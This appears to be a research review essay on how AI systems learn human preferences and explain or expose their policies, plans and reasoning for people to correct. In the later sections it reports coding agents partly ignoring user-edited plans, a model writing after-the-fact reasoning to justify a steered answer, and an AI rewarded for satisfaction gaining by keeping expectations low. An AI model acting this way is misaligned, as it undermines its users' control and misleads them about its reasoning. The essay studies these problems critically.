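In an example with invented numbers, each weight is 0.25 at the start of the game. A scout proposes a detour to a suspicious device, which would help the device goal a lot (+0.6) and exploration a little (+0.1), but do somewhat worse on time (−0.2) and gold (−0.1). The weighted sum is 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1. With β₁ = 4, the probability of acceptance is 1/(1 + e^(−0.4)), or about 0.60. With a step size of 0.2, accepting the proposal adds 0.2 × 4 × 0.40 × 0.6 ≈ 0.19 to the weight on devices. The four weights then total 1.13, so the correction subtracts about 0.03 from each.

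| Goal | Weight before | Effect of the detour | After acceptance | After rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.25 | −0.2 | 0.15 | 0.39 |
| Devices | 0.25 | +0.6 | 0.41 | 0.01 |
| Exploration | 0.25 | +0.1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Gold | 0.25 | −0.1 | 0.19 | 0.35 |

A rejection would have moved the weights further, because the scouts had given it a lower probability. With these settings, one mistaken click could lead them to give devices very little weight. This is one reason it might help to tell the commander what a route is for.

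### The answers the commander did not give

The second step resembles the reasoning of the block-stacking robot, which learned from the signal its partner could have sent but didn't. A commander who knows that the scouts are learning will pick the reply that teaches them most, so the scouts can also learn from the replies the commander didn't choose. Yuan and colleagues call this the pragmatic meaning of an answer, and compare it to hearing that someone likes "warm" coffee and concluding that they don't want it hot. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) had already applied the idea to assistance games.

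Let g(m) be the direction in which reply m would move the weights if the scouts took it literally, and let θ* be the commander's true weights. The scouts assume that the commander chooses among the eight replies with probability

q(m) ∝ exp(−β₂ ‖θ + ηg(m) − θ*‖²)

The expression between the double bars is the gap that would remain between the scouts' estimate and the truth after that reply. The smaller the gap, the more likely a helpful commander is to give the reply, and β₂ sets how strong this tendency is. The full update is

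θ ← θ + ηg(m) + 2β₂η² (g(m) − E_q[g(m′)])

The last term compares the actual reply with the average of all possible replies, weighted by how likely a helpful commander would be to give each. Since the scouts don't know θ*, they substitute the result of the literal step, θ + ηg(m).

In the detour example, with a single proposal and β₂ = 1, the scouts calculate that a helpful commander would have accepted with probability 0.57. The extra term raises the weight on devices from 0.41 to 0.48. The scouts learn faster this way, but because they treat the literal result as the truth, a mistaken acceptance would also mislead them more.

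This reasoning could go on forever, with the commander anticipating that the scouts will look for hidden meaning, and so on. Yuan and colleagues stop after one round, assuming the commander knows only how the scouts would interpret an answer literally. That seems to be about as much as people can manage during a game.

### The experiment

The participants were psychology students at two Californian universities. Yuan and colleagues gave each of them one of seven sets of weights. Four of the sets had a single dominant goal, two had a pair of equally important goals, and one valued everything except gold. The participants also fell at random into three groups, which saw different amounts of explanation:

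- The proposal-only group saw each route on the map with a plain description, such as that Scout 1 proposes to follow the blue path.
- The brief-explanation group also read what the route was good for, for instance that it was among the top 1% of sampled routes for saving time.
- The full-explanation group read, in addition, what the scout would give up for this, such as exploration and gold, and how the scouts' estimated weights were changing.

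The scouts learned and planned in the same way in every group, so any difference in what they learned had to come from the participants' answers.

To score the scouts, the researchers ranked the four goals by estimated weight and compared this ranking with the true one, using Kendall's rank correlation. The measure is based on how many pairs of goals are in the same order in both rankings. It is 1 if all pairs agree, −1 if none do, and around 0 for a random ranking. Ignoring ties, a correlation of 0.2 means the scouts had 60% of the pairs in the right order. The second row of the table shows the other scores converted in the same way.

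| | Proposals only | Brief explanation | Full explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with true ranking | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Pairs in the right order | 60% | 70% | 75% |
| Average rounds of feedback | 15.4 | 16.4 | 16.2 |
| Average minutes of play | 20.8 | 22.5 | 32.3 |

With explanations, the scouts learned more from nearly the same number of answers. The gap between the groups appeared by a quarter of the way through the game and lasted to the end. The difference between brief and full explanations was not statistically significant, though full ones made the game about ten minutes longer.

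Every second round, participants also estimated the scouts' current weights, as a measure of how well they understood the scouts. Those who saw only proposals were no better at this at the end of the game than at the beginning. Those who saw full explanations did best throughout the second half. Trust in the scouts did not differ between the groups. Yuan and colleagues suggest this was because the scouts always reached their destination and could not make a disastrous mistake.

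### Why the explanations helped

Yuan and colleagues interpret these results as a loop in which explanations help people understand the scouts' estimate, people then answer better, and the estimate improves. Two of their findings fit this interpretation poorly. People given full explanations understood the scouts better than people given brief ones, but the scouts learned no more from them. With brief explanations, the scouts' estimates were better than in the proposal-only group by the first quarter of the game, but people's understanding of the scouts was not measurably better until the end.

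Yuan and colleagues suggest two reasons why the full-explanation group's extra understanding did not help. Participants may have been too busy with the map and three sets of messages to use it. Or the answers may have been too coarse, since a person can often choose the best of eight replies without knowing much about the scouts.

A simpler account, that the explanations worked mainly because they described the options, would also explain the timing in the brief-explanation group. A blue line across a half-hidden map doesn't show what a route will achieve, so people who saw only proposals may often have accepted or rejected the wrong ones. A sentence about what the route is good for helps people judge it correctly, even if they know nothing about the scouts' weights.

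*Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers* (Huang, Huang et al., 2019) reports an experiment that separates the two better. In it, 87 people online taught a virtual learner to sort objects into three bins. Objects in an inner ring belonged in the nearest bin, and objects in an outer ring belonged in the bin of the same shape. Each person taught the task once without feedback, then again with a learner that moved to the bin it expected before the object went to the right one. This movement showed people the learner's current guess. They already knew the rules, so they needed no help judging the options.

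The effect depended on what the learner believed at the start:

| Learner's starting point | Effect of showing its guess on what it learned |
|---|---|
| Strong belief that objects go in the nearest bin | Learned better |
| No preference among possible rules | No difference |
| Unable to take shape into account | Learned worse |

When the learner was biased towards the nearest bin, people saw it make mistakes with the outer ring and gave it more examples from there. When it began with no preference, its guesses improved people's estimates of its knowledge, but this did not help them teach it. They had probably assumed from the start, correctly, that it had none.

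The learner that could not take shape into account had the problem described earlier, in which the real goal is not on the AI's list. People kept giving it examples of a rule it could not represent. Showing people the learner's guess made its final performance worse but gave them a more accurate idea of what it could do, so they at least had a chance to notice that teaching it was pointless.

The scouts also began with no preference, the condition in which Huang and colleagues found no benefit for learning. This makes it more likely that the explanations in the scout game helped by describing the routes, but a few misleading answers early in the game could still have left the scouts with a bias that the commander needed to see.

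An AI's partner also has to recognise when the AI is explaining something. Huang and colleagues repeated the biased condition with 17 students and a real robot, which looked towards the bin it expected. Nine students understood what the look meant, and the robot learned better from them when it used its gaze. The others thought the robot was watching the object or nodding, and its gaze made no difference to how well it learned from them. The robot also turned its head more slowly when it was less confident, but almost nobody noticed.

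### How far the scout result reaches

The researchers gave the commanders their weights, which made it possible to score the scouts exactly. But people rarely know their own priorities as percentages, and they may change their minds once they see what a priority would make them give up. *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) describes a set-up closer to ordinary life, in which the person and the robot each have their own reward function and neither counts as the true one. The paper examines how trust and team performance change when the robot's function is aligned with the person's.

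Anyone who knows the percentages could type them in. Yuan and colleagues ruled this out because, outside a game, people's needs may be too varied to program in advance, and a person and a machine may represent them differently. That is a fair reason to study learning from yes-or-no answers. But no group in the experiment could state even part of its preferences in words, so the experiment doesn't show that proposals and explanations work better than a short conversation would.

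How the researchers selected the data also calls for some caution. Of the 167 students who passed the introductory test, 19 failed attention checks during the game. Yuan and colleagues then removed another 13 as outliers based on their alignment scores, which were the outcome the experiment measured. This left 135 students, 45 in each group. Seven of the 13 outliers came from the full-explanation group, four from the proposal-only group and two from the brief-explanation group. The differences between the groups were probably too large for these removals to have created them, but removing extreme scores makes any difference look more certain than it is.

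A correct ranking of the goals doesn't guarantee good plans either. If the true weights are 70, 15, 10 and 5, an estimate of 28, 26, 24 and 22 has a perfect rank correlation with them, yet scouts who used it would make detours for gold when they should be hurrying to the destination. Yuan and colleagues' experiment shows that explanations helped the scouts learn what mattered most to the commander, but it doesn't show that the team achieved more. They left the effect of alignment on task performance to future work.

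### Later work

Robots that learn from physical corrections can also explain what they have learned. In a small experiment included in their 2023 review, Habibian and colleagues had 12 people teach a robot arm to assemble a chair by pushing the arm towards the right positions. In one condition, people could judge the robot's progress only from its movements. In the others, the robot showed the positions it had learned and the places where it was unsure, either on a monitor or through an augmented-reality headset and a wristband that signalled by touch. The robot measured its uncertainty by training several copies of its policy from different random starting points and checking where their chosen actions differed.

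Participants in the three conditions gave different ratings for how quickly the robot learned and how much they trusted it by the end. Habibian and colleagues conclude that showing people what a robot has learned improves the interaction for both sides. Trust may have changed here and not in the scout game because this robot, unlike the scouts, could fail at its task by reaching for the wrong place, but this is only a guess, since the study had just 12 participants.

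Many analyses of assistance games assume that the person can see exactly what the robot believes about their goals. In *Belief-Driven Value Alignment for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a simulated person instead has to infer this from the robot's actions. The person keeps 100 guesses about what the robot currently believes. Each time the robot acts, guesses that predicted the action gain weight and the others tend to drop out. The person then chooses actions that would teach a robot with those beliefs.

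Li and colleagues tested this in a cooking game and a grid game. The robot learned the simulated person's preferences better with their method than with three others, including one that also allowed for human error but ignored the person's view of the robot. They then varied how reliably the simulated person chose the best action. A nearly perfect chooser took about 80 steps to form an accurate picture of the robot's beliefs, while a somewhat less reliable one took about 140. Yet the robot learned the less reliable person's preferences better. Li and colleagues suggest that highly rational people choose actions from which the robot learns less.

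A person can know exactly what a robot believes about them while that belief is still wrong. Similarly, the full-explanation group in the scout game understood the scouts better but did not teach them better. An AI that explains itself may also need to suggest what kind of answer would help it, or accept richer answers than yes and no. Letting people change its policy directly would go further.

Tsoi, Hsiung and colleagues (2026), in *Coadaptive Value Alignment*, propose that an AI should also track its partner's trust, expectations and satisfaction, and act to improve them. For example, a robot that notices its partner losing confidence might slow down or make its movements easier to follow, even if the job takes longer. Its reward would have one part for task progress and another for the person's satisfaction. So far this is mainly a proposal. In a preliminary study, students steered a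 four-legged robot and tried to make it look competent or incompetent. Observers who didn't know the students' instructions gave ratings that matched those instructions fairly well, with a correlation of 0.69. This shows that a robot's movements affect what people think of it, but the robot did not choose those movements itself.

Tsoi and colleagues acknowledge that an AI able to improve someone's state of mind can use the same ability to manipulate them. They argue that AI systems influence people anyway, and that designers can build safeguards only if they model this influence explicitly. But rewarding satisfaction restores an incentive that the assistance game was meant to remove, because the AI's score now depends partly on how the person feels about it. Tsoi and colleagues mention that an AI might aim to exceed low expectations to produce a pleasant surprise. An AI scored this way could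 gain by keeping expectations low, and could easily do so through its explanations.

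## The case for AI policies that people can read and edit

The commander in the scout game could accept or reject a route but could not change the rule the scouts used to choose it. Someone in that position may see exactly what is wrong with a teammate and still have to correct it through hints. Paleja and colleagues (2024) argue in *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems* that seeing how a teammate makes decisions is of little use unless people can change how it makes them, so they should be able to edit an AI partner's policy between rounds of work. Human teams do something similar when they discuss a poor first attempt and agree to do the job differently.

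The proposal resembles *explanatory debugging*, which Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues described in 2015. A program shows its user the reasons for a prediction, and the user corrects those reasons instead of only marking the prediction wrong. For example, if an email program files a message under "travel" because it contains the word "flight", the user can reduce the weight of that word. Paleja and colleagues wanted people to be able to correct an AI teammate in the same way.

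### A partner that freezes

They worked with Overcooked-AI, a simplified version of the video game Overcooked that Carroll, Shah and colleagues introduced in 2019 for research on human-AI teams. Two cooks fetch ingredients, put them in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and deliver it. Both receive the same points for each delivery. In some kitchens each cook can make soup alone, while in others a barrier separates the cooks and they have to pass things across a counter.

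Paleja and colleagues first tested an AI cook that Carroll's team had published, in a ring-shaped kitchen with a counter in the middle. Handing ingredients across the counter is efficient there because it saves both cooks a lot of walking. But when the person put an ingredient on the counter, the AI stood still for about 80% of the remaining episode before putting an onion in a pot, and the team scored 0. When the person adapted to the AI's way of playing, with each cook carrying onions clockwise around the ring, the team scored 40.

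This AI had learned by playing with a simulated partner that imitated recorded human play. It had probably never learned how to respond to hand-overs of this kind because the recordings contained few or none. A single demonstration doesn't show how often such failures happen, but the person in this one had no way to tell the AI what the onion on the counter was for.

Their second example shows a less obvious failure, in which the AI plays competently but doesn't cooperate. In a kitchen called Optional Collaboration, a soup that mixes onions and tomatoes earns 50 points and a soup with one ingredient earns 30. A pair of scripted cooks that worked separately scored 306, while a pair that shared ingredients across the counter scored 408, even though sharing took extra time.

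Trained agents scored below 408. One was a neural network trained with Fictitious Co-Play, a method from Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) in which an agent practises with many partners of different skill. It averaged 295 with a simulated partner, and people who played with such agents did not score much higher than teammates working separately would. About a third of the practice partners act at random, and Paleja and colleagues suspect that this teaches the agent to do everything itself.

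### Making a trained policy readable

To let people correct such a partner, the researchers needed a policy that reinforcement learning could train and an ordinary player could read. They chose a decision tree that tests only 13 yes-or-no facts about the kitchen, such as what each cook is holding and what is in the pots. Its actions are whole tasks, such as "get an onion", and a separate route planner works out the steps.

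An ordinary decision tree is hard to train in this way, because reinforcement learning improves a policy through many small adjustments and a yes-or-no test can't change by a small amount. The researchers therefore began with a neural network in the shape of a tree. Each branching point calculates

y = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(w·x − b)))

where x is the list of facts, w gives each fact a weight, b is a threshold and α sets how sharp the decision is. The result y is a number between 0 and 1 that divides the decision between the two branches.

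Suppose the weights are 2 for "the AI is holding an onion" and 0.5 for "a soup is ready", with b = 1 and α = 1. If the AI is holding an onion and no soup is ready, y is 1/(1 + e^(−1)), or about 0.73. This mixture of facts and fractions is easy to train but hard to read, so the program keeps only one fact at each branching point, here the onion, and rounds the result to yes or no. During training, the program plays using these yes-or-no decisions but calculates the adjustments from the original mixture.

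A penalty during training pushes most of the action probabilities at each leaf towards zero, so each leaf favours a few actions. Trees with a single fixed action at each leaf would have been easier to understand, but they did not learn to play as well.

Large trees learned better than small ones, so training began with trees of 256 leaves, far too many for a person to study. A pruning program then removed every branch that the AI could never reach. For example, if one test has found that the AI is holding an onion, a second test for the same thing further down can have only one result, so the program can delete the other branch. Pruning doesn't change the AI's behaviour, yet it left only two leaves in one kitchen and three in the other. The pruned trees were easy to read partly because the AI had learned so little that its whole policy in the first kitchen depended on one yes-or-no test.

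### Rewriting the partner between rounds

After each round, the player could open the tree on screen and edit it. They could add or remove tests, change which facts the tests checked, and change the actions at a leaf or their probabilities. Someone who wanted the AI to pass tomatoes could add a test for whether it was holding one and make "place on counter" the most likely action. The tree could have up to 16 leaves, and players had no time limit for editing.

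Paleja and colleagues tested this with 50 people, ten in each of five conditions:

| Condition | AI's starting policy | Player sees the tree | What changes between rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing | Tree | Yes | Player rewrites the tree |
| Retraining | Tree | Yes | AI practises for five minutes |
| Viewing | Tree | Yes | Nothing |
| Hidden tree | Tree | No | Nothing |
| Network | Neural network | No | Nothing |

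In the retraining condition, the AI built a model of the player from recent rounds, practised with that model, and kept its old policy if practice had not helped. The network was trained with Fictitious Co-Play. Everyone played four rounds in Optional Collaboration and four in Forced Coordination, a kitchen where a barrier separates the cooks. They knew the goal was to score as highly as possible in the last round.

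Showing people the tree without letting them edit it gave no measurable benefit over hiding it. This supports half of the claim, that seeing how a teammate decides does not help much by itself. But each condition had only ten people, so the experiment could easily have missed a small benefit.

Editing helped only in the Optional Collaboration kitchen. There, people who could edit the tree had higher best scores than those who only viewed it and those who never saw it, and they improved significantly over the four rounds. In the last round, though, their advantage was significant only over the viewing group. The retraining group also improved over the rounds, so a partner can get better between rounds without the person rewriting it. No group came close to the scripted cooks' 408 points. If 16 leaves are too few to express the scripted cooks' strategy, people could not have reached it by editing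 the tree.

In Forced Coordination, no group improved significantly. The editing group's scores fell after the first round and rose again by the last. Paleja and colleagues compare this to human teams, which often get worse while members argue over how to work together. The scores may also have fallen because people damaged the tree while learning to edit it. By the third and fourth rounds, several editors had beaten the best score anyone achieved with the network, which suggests that editing can work very well for some people.

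The benefit was uneven in other ways too. Usability ratings for the editing screen averaged 58 but ranged from below 35 to above 75. In Optional Collaboration, people who already knew about decision trees improved more. Most participants were engineering students, so a typical group of workers would probably find the editing harder. The authors suggest that people might prefer to describe changes in ordinary language, and that a simulation could show them the effect of an edit before the next round.

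### Was readability the problem?

The network scored higher than all four tree conditions in Forced Coordination, and higher than all except the editing condition in Optional Collaboration. But it was already the stronger player before participants played with it, so these results don't necessarily mean that readable policies make worse teammates. With simulated partners, the network had scored 403 in Forced Coordination, compared with the tree's 315, and 295 in Optional Collaboration, compared with 171. It had also trained with 96 partners, compared with one for the tree.

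The comparison between the network and the trees therefore can't separate the effect of readability from the effect of a better starting policy. The comparison between editing and viewing is fairer, because both groups began with the same tree. But editors also spent longer thinking about the game between rounds, which may have helped them regardless of how they edited the tree.

More recent work suggests that a readable policy can still perform well. In *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues had GPT-4o write the policy. One tree predicts what the partner will do, and another chooses the AI's action based on that prediction. After a trial game, the language model looks for a branch that caused problems and proposes a fix. The program keeps the new policy only if it scores at least as well as the old one.

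In one kitchen, the language model repaired the dish-fetching rule described earlier so that the cook would first fill any pot that still had room. After this and other repairs, the score rose from 160 to about 187. The trees were tested in five kitchens, with the AI in each of the two cooks' positions. They beat all eight rival methods in eight of these ten comparisons, and beat Fictitious Co-Play in all ten.

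These comparisons used AI partners. Another test had 20 human players, but it compared only versions of the tree. The trees also relied on a hand-built program to carry out their chosen actions, which may account for some of their lead. They did worst in Forced Coordination, where a tree that had learned one partner's habits for leaving things on the counter did less well with a partner whose habits differed. A readable policy can therefore have the same fault as the cook that froze, although a person could at least find the branch responsible. Nobody in the study tried this, because the language model made all the repairs.

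### Editing an agent's plan

Most people now work with AI agents built on language models, whose policies are far too large to read. Researchers have therefore let people edit something the agent writes before it acts, usually a plan. They hope that anyone who can edit a to-do list can do this without understanding decision trees.

The largest of these experiments suggests that letting people edit can do harm. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people used an agent for six simulated everyday tasks, such as setting alarms and paying a credit-card bill. The agent wrote a plan, then carried it out one step at a time. Some participants could edit the plan, some could correct the agent's actions as it worked, some could do both and some neither.

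Plans were slightly worse on average when people could edit them. The agent's original plans were perfect for three of the tasks, and average quality fell for all three. In the alarm task, people who could edit the plan got the right outcome 75% to 82% of the time, compared with 89% to 95% for those who could not.

Editing did help with a currency task in which the agent had to make two transactions. The agent's plan combined them in one step, but the agent could take only one action per step, so one transaction never happened. None of the people who couldn't edit the plan got the task right, and only 10% to 13% of those who could split the step in two got it right.

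Most people seem not to have noticed the flaws. Among participants who could not edit, at least 79% trusted each of the three flawed plans. Letting people edit did not make their trust more accurate, and it increased their mental workload. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, an old model, and current agents write much better plans. Editing could be less useful with them, because there would be fewer flaws to fix and more correct plans to spoil.

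The participants in that study had to judge the whole plan before they saw any results. Cocoa (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024), an AI agent inside a document editor for scientists, lets people move back and forth between planning and carrying out the plan. A researcher highlights a question in their notes, and the agent proposes a list of steps, such as finding papers and comparing their methods. The researcher can rewrite, add or delete steps and assign each one to the agent or to themselves. They can also run one step, remove irrelevant papers from the results, and change the remaining steps before going on. If an edit makes later steps pointless, the agent suggests new ones.

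Sixteen researchers used both Cocoa and an ordinary chat window running the same agent. They found Cocoa easier to steer, giving it a median rating of 4 out of 5 compared with 3 for chat. Ratings for ease of use and usefulness of the results did not differ significantly. With Cocoa, they spent less of the session just inspecting the agent's output (34% against 54%) and more correcting it (15% against 3%).

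In the short lab session, most people gave every step to the agent, partly out of curiosity. Seven of them then used Cocoa for a week on their own projects and kept more steps for themselves, especially close reading and decisions about the main idea. These are encouraging signs that people want to divide work this way. But Cocoa was compared with a chat window, not with a plan that people could edit only at the start, so the comparison can't show how much moving between planning and doing contributed.

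### Editing an agent's reasoning

People can also intervene in a model's reasoning trace, before the model has settled on an answer. *Interactive Reasoning* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents Hippo, a tool that turns the long trace of the model DeepSeek-R1 into a tree of topics that people can add to, edit and delete. Hippo also looks for places where the model has made an assumption about the user, and stops there to ask. When the user has finished, Hippo replaces the original reasoning with the revised version and has the model write its answer from there.

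In the experiment, 16 people each considered two personal dilemmas, such as whether to confront a friend who keeps eating their food. They used Hippo for one and an editable plain-text trace for the other. This comparison is stricter than the Cocoa study's because both versions allowed editing.

| Average rating out of 7 | Editable text | Hippo | Significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control over the reasoning | 4.19 | 5.75 | Yes |
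| Awareness of assumptions | 4.69 | 6.25 | Yes |
| Confidence in one's own decision | 5.06 | 6.06 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with the answer | 5.50 | 6.06 | No |

People rarely changed anything unless Hippo asked them to. With the plain text, only four typed in their own experiences or opinions, and one participant said they knew they could edit but not where to begin. Hippo's questions seem to have mattered more than the freedom to edit. But another participant thought that a model that needed to check so often could not be very good.

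### Does the model follow the edited text?

When a player changes a branch of Paleja's decision tree, the AI's behaviour has to change, because the tree is the policy. Editing a language model's plan or reasoning does not guarantee a change in its behaviour. The text is only part of the input from which the model produces its next action, and its training may lead it to act differently from what the text says.

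Participants in the Hippo study saw their own details appear in the answers. One had mentioned that their friend tended to gaslight, and the final advice covered what to do if that happened. But Pang and colleagues did not systematically analyse how edits changed the model's behaviour. The tool highlights links between the reasoning and the answer, but it finds them by comparing meanings, so a highlighted passage may not have caused the sentence it matches.

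In a much larger test, *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) examined 21,120 attempts by coding agents to fix software bugs, using four language models. The standard plan told the agent to read the relevant files, write a test that reproduces the bug, fix the code and check the fix. The researchers then removed, added or reordered steps, much as a user might.

The agents only partly followed changes to the plan. When the plan left out the reproduction test, GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small often wrote one anyway, though less consistently than when they had no plan. When the plan told the agent to fix the code before reproducing the bug, Devstral-small often still reproduced the bug first. DeepSeek-V3 usually went straight to the fix, but it also tended to do that without a plan, so this is weak evidence that it was following the instruction.

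An agent that overrides a bad plan may fix more bugs, but it takes away the control that editing was supposed to give the user, who may not notice. Skipping steps can also spoil later ones. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) points out that this is a particular problem on websites, where a later action may be impossible until an earlier one has succeeded.

Liu and colleagues found that repeating the standard plan every five steps helped all four models fix more bugs. They had suspected that the plan loses influence as error messages and file contents pile up after it. A tool that lets users edit the plan could repeat the edited version in the same way. The best current models are stronger than these four and may follow plans more closely, but the four followed plans less closely on a harder set of bugs.

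Another problem with reasoning traces is that the text may not produce the answer. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), researchers altered a small model's internal state to push it towards "yes", and the model then wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player to justify its new answer. If a model can fit its reasoning to an answer in this way, correcting the false sentence may not fix the cause of the error.

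*VERS* (2026) tries to get around this by linking the text directly to the model's internal state. One program describes the state in words, and a person or program edits the description. A second program converts both descriptions back into internal states, and the difference between those states gives the direction in which to push the model. The researchers tested this on a model that sometimes interrupts its reasoning with doubts about it.

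Where the model had not doubted itself, it normally began its next paragraph with doubt 8.8% of the time. Editing the description to express doubt raised this to 35.1%. Where it had been about to write "Wait", an edit in favour of continuing lowered the rate from 96.5% to 74.2%. A random change of the same size had neither effect, so the meaning of the edits caused these shifts. The test covered only single, deliberately weak edits, and in most cases the model still did what it would have done without them.

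## The case for explanations as a check on AI advice

A person who only wants advice from an AI can reject a bad recommendation without editing the AI's policy or plan, provided they can tell that the recommendation is bad. Many researchers have hoped that if the AI explains its reasons, a person can accept good advice and catch bad advice, so that human judgement governs the result even when the AI does most of the work.

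In its strongest form, the claim is that people can check an AI's advice by recognizing a bad reason, even if the AI is better at the task. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) gives the example of an AI that diagnoses lung cancer from a scan and highlights something outside the lung. A doctor who is unsure of the diagnosis can still see that the AI has made a mistake. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) mentions a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia. Its explanations showed that it treated a history of asthma as lowering the risk, and medical experts suspected that it had learned a false pattern.

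Those experts were examining a whole model, whereas someone taking advice has to judge one recommendation at a time.

### How the check works and where it breaks

To catch a bad recommendation, a person has to:

1. read the explanation;
2. compare it with what they know about the case;
3. notice the flaw;
4. override the AI with a better answer.

People may not read the explanation closely. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, argue that people don't want to make the effort to weigh every explanation. Instead, people form a general view of how competent the AI is and follow or ignore its advice on that basis. The mere presence of an explanation can then raise their trust.

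People can make this comparison only if they have knowledge of their own. Even then, they may not use that knowledge if they see the AI's answer before thinking about the case, because people rely heavily on the first information they receive, a tendency psychologists call anchoring.

A careful reader may still find no flaw in the explanation of a wrong answer. Fok and Weld describe a film review that praises the special effects and the theme but ends by calling the film terrible. An AI that labels the review positive and highlights the praise gives a believable reason for a wrong answer. An AI can also reach the right answer for a bad reason, and a person who notices this may then reject the answer.

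A person who notices a flaw in the AI's advice may still not know the right answer. If a review must be either positive or negative, rejecting one label leaves only the other, but someone who rejects one of four answers to a logic question still has to work out which of the other three is right.

### Testing explanations with an AI no better than its users

Early experiments seemed to support explanations, because people who received AI advice with explanations did better than people working alone. Bansal and colleagues pointed out that in these studies the AI alone usually did better than both. In one, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with the AI's help, but the AI alone was right 87% of the time. When the AI is that much more accurate than the person, anything that makes the person agree with it more often will raise their score, even if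 they don't check its advice.

Bansal and colleagues therefore chose test questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. More than 1,600 crowd workers took part. Some judged whether 50 beer reviews were positive or negative, some did the same for 50 book reviews, and others answered 20 logical-reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law-school entrance test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions. Workers who judged reviews earned an extra bonus for scoring above 90%, which they could not do by copying the AI.

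Some participants worked alone. The others saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and most of these also saw an explanation of one of three kinds:

- reasons for the AI's answer;
- reasons for its two most likely answers;
- reasons for one answer when the AI was confident and for two when it was not.

For the reviews, the explanations were highlighted words or phrases. For the LSAT questions, they were short arguments that a researcher wrote or adapted from a preparation book. One condition in each review task used highlights that a researcher picked by hand, to test whether better explanations would help.

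People working with the AI did better than either did alone on all three tasks, but adding explanations to the AI's answer and confidence did not measurably improve their accuracy. On beer reviews, for example, people were right 89% of the time without explanations and 88% with reasons for the AI's answer. Participants found the hand-picked highlights more useful than the AI's own, but were no more accurate with them.

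The averages hid two opposite effects. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, so they tended to help when the AI was right and hurt when it was wrong. Book reviews were a partial exception. When the AI was wrong about a review, people who saw reasons for its answer did 5% better than people who saw only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people learned to rely on the AI less because most of its mistakes on book reviews were obvious.

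The researchers also analysed 409 participants' accounts of how they had used the AI. Of these participants, 138 said they used the explanations, but only 17 said they used them to check the AI's reasoning. Another 29 used the highlights to read faster.

The participants were crowd workers who saw the AI's advice before answering, so experts who form their own view first might do better. Still, the experiment showed that a rise in team accuracy, which had been the main evidence for explanations, could come from persuasion alone.

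### What the teams gained and lost

Riedl and Weidmann reanalysed these data in 2026. They compared the teams with a hypothetical team that gives the AI's answer whenever it is right and otherwise gives the answer of a person working alone.

On book reviews, the AI was right 84% of the time. On the other 16% of reviews, people working alone were right about 81% of the time. Perfect selection would therefore have scored

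0.84 + 0.16 × 0.81 ≈ 0.97

People alone scored 0.877, higher than the AI alone. Perfect selection between the two would have scored 0.969, a gain of 0.092. The real teams scored 0.912, a gain of 0.035, or 38% of the possible gain.

| | Book reviews | Beer reviews | LSAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 87.7% | 81.5% | 58.2% |
| AI alone | 84.0% | 84.0% | 65.0% |
| Teams | 91.2% | 88.9% | 69.3% |
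| Perfect selection | 96.9% | 97.8% | 85.5% |
| Share of available gain | 38% | 36% | 21% |
| Teams against people alone, AI right | +6.3 points | +11.3 points | +24.7 points |
| Teams against people alone, AI wrong | −10.9 points | −13.2 points | −14.2 points |

Teams did worse than people alone on all 23 items that the AI got wrong across the three tasks. They still did better overall because the AI was usually right. On book reviews, teams gained 6.3 points on the 84% of items it got right and lost 10.9 points on the rest, for a net gain of about 3.5 points. If those two effects stayed the same, the AI's help would do more harm than good once its accuracy fell below about 63%.

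People also differed widely in how much they deferred to the AI. On beer reviews and LSAT questions, their deference varied nearly as much as their judgement, so someone who does well with an accurate AI could do badly with a weaker one.

The reanalysis pools everyone who had the AI's help, with or without explanations, so it shows that this kind of advice pulls people towards the AI's mistakes, but not how much explanations contributed. When Riedl and Weidmann allowed for the small number of LSAT questions, they could not rule out that the teams' lead over the AI would disappear with a different set of questions. The losses on items that the AI got wrong, however, held up in all three tasks.

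### Explanations that let people verify the answer

Fok and Weld, who both worked on the original experiment, argue that most explanations describe how the AI reached its answer, but that people need a way to verify that the answer is correct.

Suppose an AI says there is a way through a maze. Without an explanation, a person has to trust the AI or solve the maze themselves. If the AI draws the path, the person can check whether it crosses a wall. Fok and Weld compare this to NP-complete problems, which have no known fast general method of solution, but whose proposed solutions are quick to check.

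The same kind of explanation can be enough to check one answer but not another. If someone asks where Einstein was born, a highlighted sentence from a trusted encyclopedia confirms the answer. Highlighted praise in a film review doesn't confirm that the review is positive, because the verdict may come later. If the task is to find the nearest of three exits in a maze, a path to one exit gives little information about the other two. Fok and Weld predict that showing the shortest path to each exit would help, though they did not test this.

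On this view, an explanation doesn't have to be faithful to help with a single decision. If an AI guesses that there is a way through the maze and then finds a path to justify the guess, the path is just as easy to check.

To support the theory, Fok and Weld list 29 comparisons from earlier studies. They judged that the explanations allowed verification in only five of these, and in all five the team beat both partners. In the other 24, the team either failed to beat both partners or also beat them without explanations.

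The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves, after the studies had appeared. At least one of their five successes is also doubtful. They include Feng and Boyd-Graber's study of quiz questions, but Bansal and colleagues had listed what appears to be the same study among those in which the AI alone did best.

The theory also does not help with many important decisions. For example, no one can use an explanation to verify whether a defendant will reoffend, because that depends partly on things that have not happened yet.

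### Whether checking is worth the effort

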